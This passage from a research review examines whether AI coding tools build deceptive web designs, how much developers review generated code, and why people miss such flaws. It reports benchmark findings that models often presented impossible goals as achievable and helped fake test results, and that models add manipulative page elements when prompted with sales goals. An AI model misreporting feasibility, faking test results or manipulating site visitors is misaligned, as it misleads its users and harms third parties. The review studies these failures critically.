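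That overlap fits the most common explanation, which is imitation. Lin worries that models learn manipulation from the web as if it were standard practice, and Mehta and colleagues argue much the same. On this view, a model writes a deal banner with a countdown because that is the kind it has seen most often.

The pattern across components also supports this explanation, because visitors to a real shop would expect a countdown in a deal banner but not in a search bar. *Dark Patterns at Scale* found deceptive designs more often on popular sites, which may serve as examples for other shops and perhaps for models.

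A similar thing seems to happen with outdated code. *Comparing the Quality of Code Generated by Vibe Coding Tools* (2026) reports 204 uses of deprecated functions, which programmers should no longer use, in projects from the app builder Lovable. It attributes them to models over-representing whatever was common in their training data, even after the advice has changed. That study took this explanation from earlier research and did not test it either. If the explanation is right, a model could keep producing a once-popular sales trick after regulators have turned against it.

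A study by Mehta and colleagues offers some weak evidence. To build a training set, they had a model rebuild real web pages as clean ones, to which they would later add flaws on purpose. Some of the rebuilt pages already had flaws. But most of the 19 problems the researchers checked for concern accessibility, layout or ease of use, so this does not show that the rebuilt pages contained deceptive designs.

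Repeating Chen and colleagues' audit without the instruction to resemble real shops would be a simple way to test whether that instruction causes the countdowns or the model adds them by default. Neither audit included this comparison, so imitation remains a plausible but largely untested explanation.

### Taking a sales goal as permission

The goal in the prompt is the only cause that researchers have deliberately varied. Deceptive designs became more common when the prompt favoured the business, even though a model can pursue larger orders honestly, with better photographs or clearer delivery times. The simplest reading is that the model treats the goal as permission to manipulate, since nobody has ruled that out and it is a familiar way to sell.

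Newer models seem to have a similar weakness in other kinds of work. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on tasks from software projects. In some tasks the user wanted something impossible, such as proof from a few tests that a program had no defects. In 49.88% of these cases, the models recognised the problem but still presented the goal as achievable. In other tasks the user openly asked for help in misleading someone, for example by faking test results, and the models helped in 64.29% of cases. Both figures are for requests without added reward or pressure.

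These were engineering tasks such as defect reports, and most shop owners do not ask for deception outright, so neither percentage measures how common manipulative web pages are. Still, the result makes it harder to assume that recent models will protect third parties when doing so conflicts with what a client wants.

A sales goal cannot be the whole explanation, because more than half of the components were deceptive without one. Every request concerned an online shop, which could itself imply a sales goal, but 46.7% of components were still deceptive when the prompt told the models to put users first. Chen and colleagues suggest that usability advice can itself lead to persuasion. In several cases, a model pursued "high visibility" with a banner in vibrant gradient colours, which then counted as deceptive. Their explanation therefore concerns how components were labelled as much as how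 the models behaved.

### Leaving things out

In the 2025 audit, 84 of the 175 deceptive-design labels, or nearly half, were for something the model left out. Forty-one components lacked a close button, and 24 sign-up forms did not present terms of service or a privacy policy. Ten components showed positive reviews without explaining how the shop had picked them. Four offered extras without a price, three carts had no way to remove a product or go back to shopping, and two membership forms advertised a free first month but gave no details of later charges.

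None of this requires a manipulative aim, or even a manipulative example to copy. The request for the sign-up form was one sentence long: "A widget that allows users to sign up for a membership." A form with a box for an email address and a button satisfies it. The close button may have an even duller explanation, which is that making one work usually takes JavaScript, and the audit allowed only HTML and CSS. (The models could still have drawn one.)

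Models evidently neglect people's needs even when doing so serves no business goal. A shop gains nothing from a page that some of its customers cannot use. Yet when Huq (2026), in *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites*, had coding agents build 90 websites for three projects, none was fully accessible, and the average site had about 80 faulty elements.

Omissions still tend to favor the shop over the customer. A request usually describes what the shop wants, such as a sign-up or a sale, and leaves out what only the customer needs, such as a price or a way to cancel. But omission cannot explain countdown timers and low-stock warnings, because a person or model has to add them.

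### Rewards for striking pages

After a model has learned from existing text and code, its developers usually train it further on feedback, such as human ratings or automatic test results. If raters tend to prefer bold, busy pages, the model could learn to produce pages with glowing buttons and flash sales. This would explain why interface interference is so common.

A developer who trained a model on people's approval of web pages could reward manipulation by accident, and two studies indirectly support this explanation. In a study by Si and colleagues that the 2025 audit cites, people judged pages by the model GPT-4V to be better designed than the originals in 64% of cases. In the shoe shop experiment, 17 of the 20 participants were satisfied with pages that all contained deceptive designs. But neither result shows that anyone used these opinions for training, or that people liked the pages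 for their manipulative parts.

Mehta and colleagues, by contrast, write that developers mostly optimise models for code that works, often by running it against tests, and give them very little feedback on interface quality. Many of these models are never shown the page their code produces. On this account, training fails to penalise the faint refusal link, rather than rewarding it, because the link works and the tests pass.

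Direct evidence could come from comparing the same model before and after the feedback stage, or from asking raters to choose between two pages that differ only in a countdown. Neither Mehta and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues did this, so the idea remains a conjecture. Experiments support the sales goal much more strongly as a cause, and omission is easy to see in the labels. Imitation is the most likely source of the countdowns that appear when nobody mentions sales.

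### The two reasoning models

Chen and colleagues also suggest that reasoning may make models better at producing deceptive web pages. The two models with the highest rates of deceptive designs, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 Beta, are the ones they describe as reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering. Earlier research had found that such steps can make a model better at deceiving.

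Four models are too few to show that reasoning leads to more deceptive designs. Different companies made them, with different data and training, and any of those differences could explain a gap of a few percentage points. Neither Gemini nor Grok differed significantly from GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model. Both differed significantly only from DeepSeek-V3, so DeepSeek's low rate may be what needs explaining. The researchers also do not state whether Grok's reasoning mode was on. When interface interference is excluded, GPT-4.1 has more deceptive designs than Gemini. A fair test would give the same requests to one model with its reasoning on and then off.

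### Models, agents and app builders of 2026

All four models in the larger audit date from 2025 or earlier, and their makers have since released successors. The audit also tested the models on their own, whereas many people now use agents that edit a whole project or app builders that publish the result. There appears to be no public audit of deceptive designs in pages made with these newer tools.

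Lin's proposed audit would fill part of the gap. Besides the plain and sales-minded requests, it would include a creative one and a hostile one that asks for a cancellation process as difficult as possible. Lin wants to compare types of tool, but 600 designs, at 50 for each combination of tool and request type, would cover only one tool of each type. A difference between agents and app builders could therefore be a difference between two products.

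Software would first flag low contrast, unequal buttons and phrases such as "offer expires", and people would then check the flagged designs. This would save a lot of work but probably miss many omissions, such as the lack of a privacy notice, because the software checks only what is present in the design.

The best part of the proposal is a Deception Severity Index, which addresses a weakness in the existing counts, where a bright button weighs as much as a hidden subscription. Each deceptive design would score 1 point if it is mildly manipulative (a message that shames people for refusing, for example), 3 if it causes a significant loss of time or privacy, and 5 if it causes direct financial or legal harm. Each tool's score would be the sum of these points, so a tool that produced ten shaming messages would score 10, the same as a tool that produced two free trials that turn into paid subscriptions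 without warning. Whether those are equally bad is debatable, but the index makes its weights explicit.

Lin's paper mentions a "current corpus" of more than 600 interfaces, so the work may be under way, but no results appear to have come out.

App builders are the most important gap in the evidence because of their scale. According to *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026), Lovable alone reported around 200,000 projects built or updated per day by early 2026. In that study, 73 graduate students each used Lovable to make a promotional website for a different real business. Those sites would have been suitable to check for deceptive designs, but the researchers studied how much the sites' designs varied.

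The current rate of deceptive designs is therefore unknown for all of these tools. It could be well below 52.5% if developers have trained their models to avoid such designs or if most requests are for harmless parts of a page. It could also be higher, because app builders produce whole sites with working JavaScript, which can include fake endorsements and restarting timers that a static component lacks.

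## Do developers read generated code before they accept it?

Most professional developers say they check AI-written code, though many don't do it every time. Project records show that their colleagues now look at a smaller share of the changes and comment on fewer of them. There is much less evidence about people who build software alone, and hardly any about app-builder users who cannot program, even though this last group is the most likely to publish a page whose code nobody has read. No published study appears to measure the review of front-end code separately or examine whether reviewers consider a page's effect on its visitors.

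Developers who say they checked generated code may not have read it. *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* (Määttä, Arif and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which users of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, checked code by reading it, running it, using other software to look for errors, consulting documentation or matching it against familiar patterns. Määttä and colleagues consider it unclear how professionals evaluate generated code, and plan to interview 20 to 50 of them to find out.

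### What professionals say

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, asked users in its latest annual survey how much they trust "the output from AI tools or AI agents" in their workflow (Stack Overflow, 2026). The 14,304 people who answered chose among six statements.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
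| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure / I do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow announced in 2026 that 87% of respondents had some trust in AI output, up from 31% a year earlier, but the two surveys offered different answers, and the 87% includes people who trust AI only with low-risk tasks. Stack Overflow (2025) asked about trust in "the accuracy of the output from AI tools", with answers from "highly trust" to "highly distrust". Of 33,244 respondents, about 33% expressed trust and 46% distrust. A developer who always checks AI output before using it might have chosen "somewhat distrust" in 2025 and the top answer in the table in 2026 without changing any habits.

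People who gave the top answer said they trust output that is easy to check, but they may or may not check it.

Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that Stack Overflow recruits its volunteer survey respondents mainly through its own website, blog and email list. The 2026 survey also stopped asking whether respondents were professional developers, which makes it harder to track professionals from year to year.

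Sonar, which sells automated code-checking software, came closer to asking about behaviour. In its survey of more than 1,100 developers, 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code to be functionally correct, yet only 48% said they always check AI-assisted code before committing it (recording it in the project's history). Sonar's announcement also promotes automated review, so the company has an interest in showing a wide gap between distrusting code and checking it. The real gap may be narrower, because "fully" and "always" set strict standards. The 52% who don't always check could include developers who occasionally skip a one-line change as well as those who never check.

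People can also check code without understanding it. In a 2026 LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and team leads in the United States and Europe, reported by Inc. Russia, 82% said staff still check most or all AI-generated code by hand. But 58% understood only the general intention of the code, and another 11% mostly checked whether it ran and passed its automated tests. Only 14% said their company consistently applied clear review rules.

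A reviewer who checks only the general intention of a checkout form, which is to take an order, will approve it whether or not it also signs customers up for advertising.

TechRadar's *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code* reports that 81% of teams surveyed by TestMu AI, which sells software testing, had merged AI-generated code they did not fully understand. This is compatible with LeadDev's 82%, since a team can check nearly everything and still merge something it doesn't fully understand. A team may have answered yes because of a single such merge, so the figure is a poor guide to how often this happens.

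### Pull requests at one company

Surveys cannot show whether developers do what they say. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) instead uses records of 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized software company, from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling engineers' productivity with AI within a year, measured in merged pull requests per engineer.

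The company roughly reached its goal. The 564 developers with at least three active months averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Not all of that increase is due to AI. The researchers' main estimate of AI's effect, which compares each developer with colleagues in the same month, is a 1.46-fold increase.

Review changed considerably over the study period.

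| Measure | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Pull requests that the company merged | 91% | 85% |

Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier number, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month. Reviewers mostly handled the extra work by approving pull requests without a comment, and these approvals roughly doubled per reviewer.

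An approval without a comment doesn't prove that nobody read the change, since a careful reviewer may find nothing to object to. But reviewers had twice as many changes to review, and the typical change had grown by almost three quarters, so they probably spent less time on each line.

The percentages understate the increase in code that no human reviewed, because the total number of pull requests also grew. If 100 pull requests became 310, the number without any human review would have risen from 11 to about 99. This calculation is rough because the two comparisons may not start from the same months.

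He et al. compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, controlling for size. Those that the company had labelled as AI-written were about as likely as the others to get a human review, and after June 2025 they received about 9% more human comments. The decline therefore seems to have affected all code, including what people still wrote themselves. By the end, though, about 90% of pull requests carried the AI label, which left few others for comparison.

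The study covered one company, which had unlimited AI budgets and a public target for output. The researchers regard its productivity gain as an upper bound, and its loss of human review may be unusually large for the same reasons. The company also sells to other businesses, and one that sells directly to consumers might review its pages differently.

### What a flat revert rate can show

At this company, the share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly while human review declined. He and colleagues call the merge rate essentially flat. It fell by six percentage points, which is a small change in the share merged, but the share that did not merge rose from 9% to 15%.

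These figures count against the worry that lighter review let through many changes that broke the product. If it had, developers would have had to undo many of them, and the revert rate would probably have risen. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, but they don't rule out slower damage.

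The revert rate does not show that people reviewed the code well. It would be much the same if automated reviewers had caught the mistakes that people used to catch, if human reviewers had never caught many mistakes, or if the mistakes were still in the product, undiscovered.

Revert counts also miss some problems, because developers often repair a bad change with another change instead of undoing it. Reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times the earlier level, but total pull requests per developer rose faster. The researchers counted the pull requests that were reverts but did not trace which earlier changes they undid, so their data cannot show whether developers undid AI-written code more often than other code.

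The revert rate is nearly useless for detecting deceptive designs. Developers revert a change only when they notice a problem and consider it worth undoing. Customers harmed by a pre-ticked newsletter box have no access to the code, and at most they unsubscribe or complain. A company could put such a box in every checkout form without affecting its revert rate.

### Other companies and open-source projects

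*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) suggests that the decline in review extends beyond one company. It covers 224 organisations, mostly prominent AI developers, with 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. It counts a pull request as reviewed if at least one person other than the author formally reviewed it. By that measure, the review rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for AI pull requests than for the rest.

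The gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor. This suggests that a few people who submit many AI pull requests with little review account for most of it, and that the typical contributor gets about as much review with AI as without it. Among people the study calls "fleet operators", who presumably run many agents at once, the share of pull requests reviewed by someone other than the author fell from about half in early 2024 to under 30%, or 40% in repositories that were active throughout.

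Human comments per thousand lines of code also fell, for both AI and non-AI pull requests. The study treats this as a sign of reduced attention, but longer changes could explain part of the drop, since two comments on a change give a lower rate if the change is twice as long. The comparison between the two groups is also less reliable because only 17% of pull requests carried a detectable trace of AI by the end, and many AI-written changes were probably counted as non-AI.

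Studies of open-source projects, where anyone can read the code and propose changes, appear to disagree. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79.0% of merged pull requests made by people working with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) examined pull requests that coding agents generated. Projects merged these faster on average than human pull requests, but those from four of the five agents drew more comments.

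Both results can be true, because a few long discussions will raise an average even if most pull requests get no comments. The two studies also cover different ways of working, and a maintainer may examine a pull request from an agent more closely than one from a person who used AI. Review bots wrote about half of the comments at the company that He and colleagues studied, so a study has to exclude bot comments before it can treat the rest as a sign of human attention.

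Merge speed is also a poor measure of how carefully developers review code. Projects merged work by OpenAI's agent Codex fastest and with the fewest comments, but *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* suggests that people may give Codex simpler tasks. Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, analysed 40,214 pull requests and found that the submitter's characteristics mattered most for whether a project merged them. They also note earlier reports that projects merge agents' pull requests less often than human ones, so people or automated checks are rejecting a good deal of this work.

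Much of the 79.0% could come from open-source projects with a single maintainer, who has nobody else to review the code. *On Autopilot?* also reports a finding that is harder to explain. When people worked with AI, contributors who owned little of a project's existing code got their changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. The reverse was true for work without AI. Newcomers may have used AI for easier tasks, but projects would normally check their changes most carefully.

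### Before a colleague sees the code

Pull requests show only what happens after the author has finished. The author may have read every line already, or none of them.

Sabouri and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Dynamics in AI-Assisted Development*, surveyed 29 developers and watched 10 work with an AI assistant. The developers often changed their minds about code they had accepted and kept only 52% of the original suggestions. Some developers accept code first and examine it afterwards, which may be easier once the code is in place and they can run it.

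The 52% doesn't measure how often developers review code, because someone may delete accepted code that crashed without having read it, or keep code after reading it closely. The sample was also very small, with only ten developers, and they were judging individual suggestions. An agent that edits twenty files produces far more code to reconsider.

The best usage data on agents come from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company reported that new users let the agent act without approving each step in roughly 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

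Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. Beginners approve each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong. That is plausible, but a user who interrupts the agent was watching its progress and may not have read the code. A developer who approves nothing along the way may still read the whole diff at the end. The experienced users are also those who kept using the product, so they may have trusted it more from the start.

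The data don't separate professionals from people building something for themselves, so they can't show which group leaves the agent unsupervised. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that people can safely give its agent more freedom.

### Careful professionals and vibe coders

Studies that observe or interview people have produced two very different sets of findings. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), Huang, Reyna and colleagues observed 13 experienced developers who use agents and surveyed 99. These developers liked the speed but kept control of the design and implementation because they cared about software quality. They used their expertise to direct the agents and make up for the agents' weaknesses.

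*Vibe Coding in Practice* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2025) examined 518 first-hand accounts of vibe coding from 101 sources, such as posts and articles by practitioners. Many of these practitioners skipped testing, used the output without changing it or asked the AI to check its own work. Most considered the code fast to produce but flawed, so they were often aware of the risk.

The findings differ partly because of how the researchers chose their subjects. Huang and colleagues looked for experienced professionals, who have reputations to protect and often colleagues who will see the code. People may also work more carefully when a researcher is watching. Fawzy and colleagues looked for accounts of vibe coding. People who call their work vibe coding are more likely to accept code without reading it, and those who write about it online may have had unusually good or bad experiences.

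The same developer could belong in both studies, reading every change at work and none in a weekend project, so neither study can show what share of all developers read generated code before accepting it.

Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, which had a broader sample, asked whether vibe coding was part of respondents' professional work. Of 26,564 people, 72% said no, another 5% said no emphatically, and about 15% gave some form of yes. The question defined vibe coding as "the process of generating software from LLM prompts", which would include a developer who generates code and then reads all of it. Nearly half of the survey's respondents used AI tools every day, so many of those who said no were probably rejecting the term's careless reputation. Their answers give some evidence of how they want to work, but only weak evidence of how much generated code they read.

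### People without a colleague

In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 10.5% of respondents worked in an organisation of one, up from 3.9% the year before, so about one in ten had no colleague in the organisation who could look at their code. The survey's overview page presents the increase as a move into freelancing, but Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) states that the share of freelancers, contractors and self-employed people stayed about the same. The increase may therefore partly reflect who took the survey or how they described their work.

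No study cited here measures how often solo developers read generated code before they accept it. The pull-request studies are little help, because they count only review by another person. Solo developers have reason to read the code carefully, since they will have to fix whatever breaks, but reading takes time they could spend on the next feature.

People who use an app builder because they cannot program can't usefully read the code. Professionals mostly use AI where they can judge the result. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 67% of those who develop with AI used it to generate code in areas they already knew. He et al. cite a later study by Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe as evidence that the ability to evaluate and debug AI output is still concentrated among experienced developers.

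There are no good figures on how thoroughly non-programmers check the finished page instead of the code. The shoe shop experiment offers a hint, since its participants knew some HTML and JavaScript but still mostly judged their pages by appearance and whether the features worked, and people with no programming knowledge have little else to go on.

The lack of evidence about non-programmers matters more than the uncertainty about professionals. At the company that He and colleagues studied, 68% of pull requests still had a human reviewer at the end. The comparable figure for pages that non-programmers publish from app builders may be close to zero, but nobody seems to have measured it.

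### Front-end code and the people who use it

*The Hype Meets the Data* (2026), a blog post about a survey of 7,258 web developers, reports that the average share of their code generated by AI doubled in a year, from about 28% to 56%. These figures are the developers' own estimates, and they don't show how much of the generated code anyone read.

He et al. do not report review separately for front-end code, and the company's code combined an older Ruby system with newer services in several languages. Even surveys that ask about checking may include too few front-end specialists to support conclusions about them. Määttä et al.'s survey in Finland had 163 respondents. Seven were front-end developers, although another 37 were full-stack developers, who work on both the visible page and the server.

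Developers could check front-end code more or less thoroughly than other code. They can easily see the result in a browser without reading the code, but for the same reason they may read it less closely than code that handles payments or passwords. A page that looks right can still contain a pop-up that appears only when a visitor tries to leave, or a timer that restarts when it runs out.

The surveys and pull-request studies also don't measure whether reviewers consider the interests of the people who will use the product. Sonar asked about functional correctness, LeadDev asked about understanding, and the pull-request studies count comments, approvals and merges. Those counts don't distinguish a comment that objects to a misleading discount from one that corrects a variable name.

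Companies may not be collecting this information either. In LeadDev's survey, only 22% of respondents said their company tracks defects that appear after release, and 24% said their company does not track the performance of its reviews at all. Even a list of defects would often omit a deceptive design, because the code behind it works as written.

Researchers could test this directly by giving developers a set of otherwise ordinary pull requests, some with a pre-ticked box or a missing cancel button and others with a programming error, and counting how many people object to each problem. They could also include people who use app builders by running the same test with finished pages instead of code.

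## Why do people check less carefully, and why are manipulative designs easy to miss?

People tend to check an automated system less closely once it has worked well for a while. Psychologists have shown this in flight simulators, and some experiments with programmers suggest the same, although the evidence from programmers is weaker than it first looked. Deceptive designs are also easy to miss because the page does what its builder asked for, so even a careful reviewer who only checks whether it works will find nothing wrong.

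### Watching a machine that usually works

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic description of the problem, based on operators in automated industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. A company automates a process because a machine controls it better than the operator does, and then asks the operator to make sure the machine is controlling it properly. Bainbridge argued that operators will not monitor a system effectively if it has run acceptably for a long time. She also cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching for rare events for more than about half an hour.

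It is hard to force people to pay attention. A traditional method was to make operators keep a written log, but Bainbridge noted that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A developer who has to approve each of an agent's forty changes can probably click "approve" without noticing what each one does.

Later researchers named two parts of the problem. Automation complacency is checking a system less because it usually works, and automation bias is following a system's output instead of finding and weighing information oneself. A shop owner who stops opening the pages an assistant builds is complacent. One who wonders about a ticked newsletter box but keeps it because the assistant recommended it shows automation bias. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, attributes both mainly to how people divide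 their attention.

On this account, people check a system less after it has given good output many times in a row, because they have other work to do and checking has turned up nothing. When a fault appears, they are busy with something else, or they look at the output without comparing it with anything. The review found complacency when people had several tasks competing for their attention. A developer who answers messages while an agent edits the project is in that situation.

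Shifting attention away from checking can be reasonable. If a system is right 99 times out of 100, the time spent checking it could usually be put to better use. Whether skipping the check is justified depends on how much harm the hundredth case does and who suffers it. With a web shop, the builder saves the time, but a fault may harm a customer.

### The flight simulator experiments

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment that separates these errors from ordinary inattention. Eighty students flew a simple simulated aircraft. They had to keep a marker on a moving target with a joystick, press a button at certain points on a map and respond when any of several gauges went into the red. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended what to do.

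The aid failed to announce six of 100 events, and for another six it gave an instruction that the map or gauges contradicted. The researchers had told participants that the aid could fail but that the other instruments were always accurate. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) names the researchers as Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, and their paper as "Does Automation Bias Decision-making?"

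| Average result per participant | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events, out of the six that the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of six | 3.92 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses, out of all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

People with the aid missed 41% of the events it did not announce, while people without it missed only 3% of the same events, so the events were not hard to see. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, participants followed it about two-thirds of the time, even though the accurate reading was on the same screen.

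The last row of the table matters just as much. Participants did better overall with the aid than without it, so an assistant that introduces new mistakes can still be worth having. But the total weights every event equally, so it would be misleading if the mistakes people made with the aid were also the most harmful.

Participants underestimated the aid on average, thinking it announced about 81% of events when the true figure was 94%, so blind trust doesn't explain the result very well. Errors were more common among those who felt the aid was there to take over responsibility for the task. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that people can distrust a system and still leave the checking to it. A developer who says in a survey that AI code is unreliable may therefore be no more careful than one who trusts it.

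These students only needed to look at their instruments, which were always right, but a developer checking a generated web page has no instrument that shows whether a sign-up form is fair to customers.

### Practice, instructions and a second person

Skitka then tested whether several measures would make people more careful, using 144 students who worked alone or in pairs. Some were told they could check the aid's instructions against the other instruments, others were told they had to, and some also learned about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them. Half the participants saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction from the aid.

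Only the lesson about the errors had a measurable effect. People who received it followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 in the group with ordinary training. That is about a third fewer, but still more than two in five. Neither ordering people to check nor the "Verify" prompt made a significant difference. Nothing reduced the number of unannounced events that people missed.

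Working in pairs did not help either. This is a concern for software teams, since a pull request relies on a second person to catch what the first one missed. However, the second student had only seconds to react while also solving arithmetic problems, whereas a colleague reviewing code can take as long as they like. The result casts doubt on whether two reviewers are twice as good as one, but it doesn't show that the second is useless.

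*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reviews the wider literature and reaches a similar conclusion. It found complacency in both experts and beginners, and simple practice did not overcome it. It also concluded that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, which fits Skitka's data if "prevent" means "eliminate".

One objection is that these findings put too much blame on the person. Alberdi et al. (2009), who studied computer support in health care, argue that the term "over-reliance" can misdescribe why people go wrong and lead to remedies that don't work. Training, a popular remedy, does not address every cause. Similarly, telling someone building a web page to rely less on the assistant will not make them open a cancellation screen they had no reason to visit.

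### Rare faults, and faults nobody counts

Research on visual search gives another reason why people miss faults. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered images, a task like screening airport baggage. People missed about 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but about 30% when only one image in 100 did. People who almost never find anything seem to give up sooner and say "nothing there" more readily.

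This fits bugs in generated code quite well, because better models make obvious bugs rarer and so give reviewers less reason to keep looking. It fits deceptive designs less well, because they were not rare in Chen and colleagues' audit, where about half of the components contained one.

The effect could still apply if what matters is how often a person *thinks* they have found a fault. A developer who has seen hundreds of pre-ticked boxes and never considered one a fault believes they have seen none. Nothing corrects them, because an unwanted subscription produces no error message. This is conjecture, and it differs somewhat from complacency, because someone who never learned to recognize a fault can't become less careful about looking for it.

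### Perry and colleagues' security experiment

Security is the closest well-studied case in programming, since insecure code, like a manipulative design, can do exactly what was asked and harm somebody later. The best-known experiment, *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022), gave 47 people, mostly students, short programming tasks with security pitfalls. Thirty-three could use an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model, 14 could not, and everybody could search the web. The table shows how many wrote a secure answer, whether or not it fully worked.

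| Task | Secure with the assistant | Secure without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message so that others can verify its source | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one permitted folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Format a number in the language C | 21% | 14% |

The group with the assistant did worse than the group without it on four of the five tasks, yet on average its members rated their own answers as more secure on every task. Among people who used the assistant, those who gave insecure answers tended to trust it more. In the file task, their average trust rating was 4.0, compared with 1.5 for those who gave secure answers.

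Participant 1008 shows how someone can check code and still miss the fault. The assistant supplied insecure code for signing a message and left out a line needed to run it. The participant worked out the missing line from the error messages, tested whether the code worked but not whether it was secure, and submitted it when the tests passed. Another participant said of an uncertain detail, "I will test this later but I'll trust my AI for now".

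The experiment is often cited as a warning about AI code, but it was small. In the signing task, 3% and 21% mean one person out of 33 and three out of 14. When the researchers pooled all five tasks and adjusted for experience, the difference between the groups had a p-value of 0.056, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Codex was also far weaker than today's models, so the result is better evidence about early AI coding tools than about current ones.

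### Later experiments on security

Other studies have not consistently found the same harm. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) summarises two early experiments. Sandoval and colleagues had 58 students write a shopping list program in C, and those with an AI assistant introduced security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than those without one. Asare and colleagues gave 25 people two problems, and they wrote more secure code with GitHub Copilot on the harder one and did about equally well with or without it on the easier one.

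Jost and colleagues then ran their own, much larger experiment. They hired 159 developers, many of them freelancers, to build part of a web application where users could register, log in and manage a list of links. One group used no AI, another used the free version of Google's Gemini and a third used the paid version. The researchers checked for five common weaknesses, such as careless password storage, and found no significant difference between the groups. Programming experience made the code more secure, and Gemini could not fully make up for a lack of it.

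Jost and colleagues found no significant difference, but they chose a sample large enough to have a good chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so they could have missed a small one. Still, their study had more than three times as many participants as Perry and colleagues' and a more realistic task. The claim that an AI assistant generally makes people write less secure code now looks doubtful.

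The finding about misplaced confidence has held up better, though not as an effect of AI. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) reports an experiment in which people wrote code for an encrypted connection and for OAuth, a standard way of giving one service access to an account on another. None of the solutions was fully secure, with or without Copilot, but most participants were confident in theirs. Five people without Copilot and two with it recognised that their OAuth code was insecure, compared with three and one for the encrypted connection. Copilot had no statistically significant effect on these self-assessments.

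People evidently judge their own code poorly in areas they don't know well, whether they or an AI wrote it. If the same is true of deceptive design, going back to writing pages by hand would not solve the problem.

A study by Oh and colleagues, described by Jost and colleagues, comes closer to testing automation bias. In a laboratory, 30 professional developers wrote code, some with an assistant deliberately "poisoned" to suggest insecure code. Those developers were more likely to write insecure code. So professionals do accept bad suggestions, at least when a tool keeps making them.

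These experiments probably make people look more careful about security than they usually are. Perry and colleagues introduced their tasks as security-related, Jost and colleagues asked participants to pay attention to security, and the participants in the Copilot study knew that somebody would evaluate security. A person who asks an app builder for a checkout page gets no such reminder about manipulation.

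### Where programmers look, and what they learn

Security scores measure the code people submitted, but eye-tracking is a more direct measure of how closely they read it. In *How Readable is Model-generated Code?* (2022), Al Madi recorded the gaze of 21 programmers and found that they paid less visual attention to code from Copilot than to code from a human partner, although the two were about equally complex and readable. We would expect this if the programmers were complacent. But the study was small and used an early tool, and paying less attention is only a problem if it makes people miss more.

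Checking also requires knowledge, which people may not acquire if an assistant does the work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had 52 developers complete a short task with a Python library that was new to them. Those who could use an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who wrote the code by hand, and the AI group did not finish significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about debugging (finding and fixing errors). The study came from Anthropic, which had no commercial reason to want this result.

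Bainbridge had the same worry in the 1980s. She thought the first automated plants relied on operators who had learned to run them by hand, and that later operators would lack those skills. The Anthropic study covered only one short task and a quiz taken straight afterwards, so it cannot show what happens over a career. It also tested knowledge of a programming library, not the ability to recognise deceptive designs. Few programmers learned that skill by writing such designs, so AI may have little of it to erode.

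### Lost intent and tired reviewers

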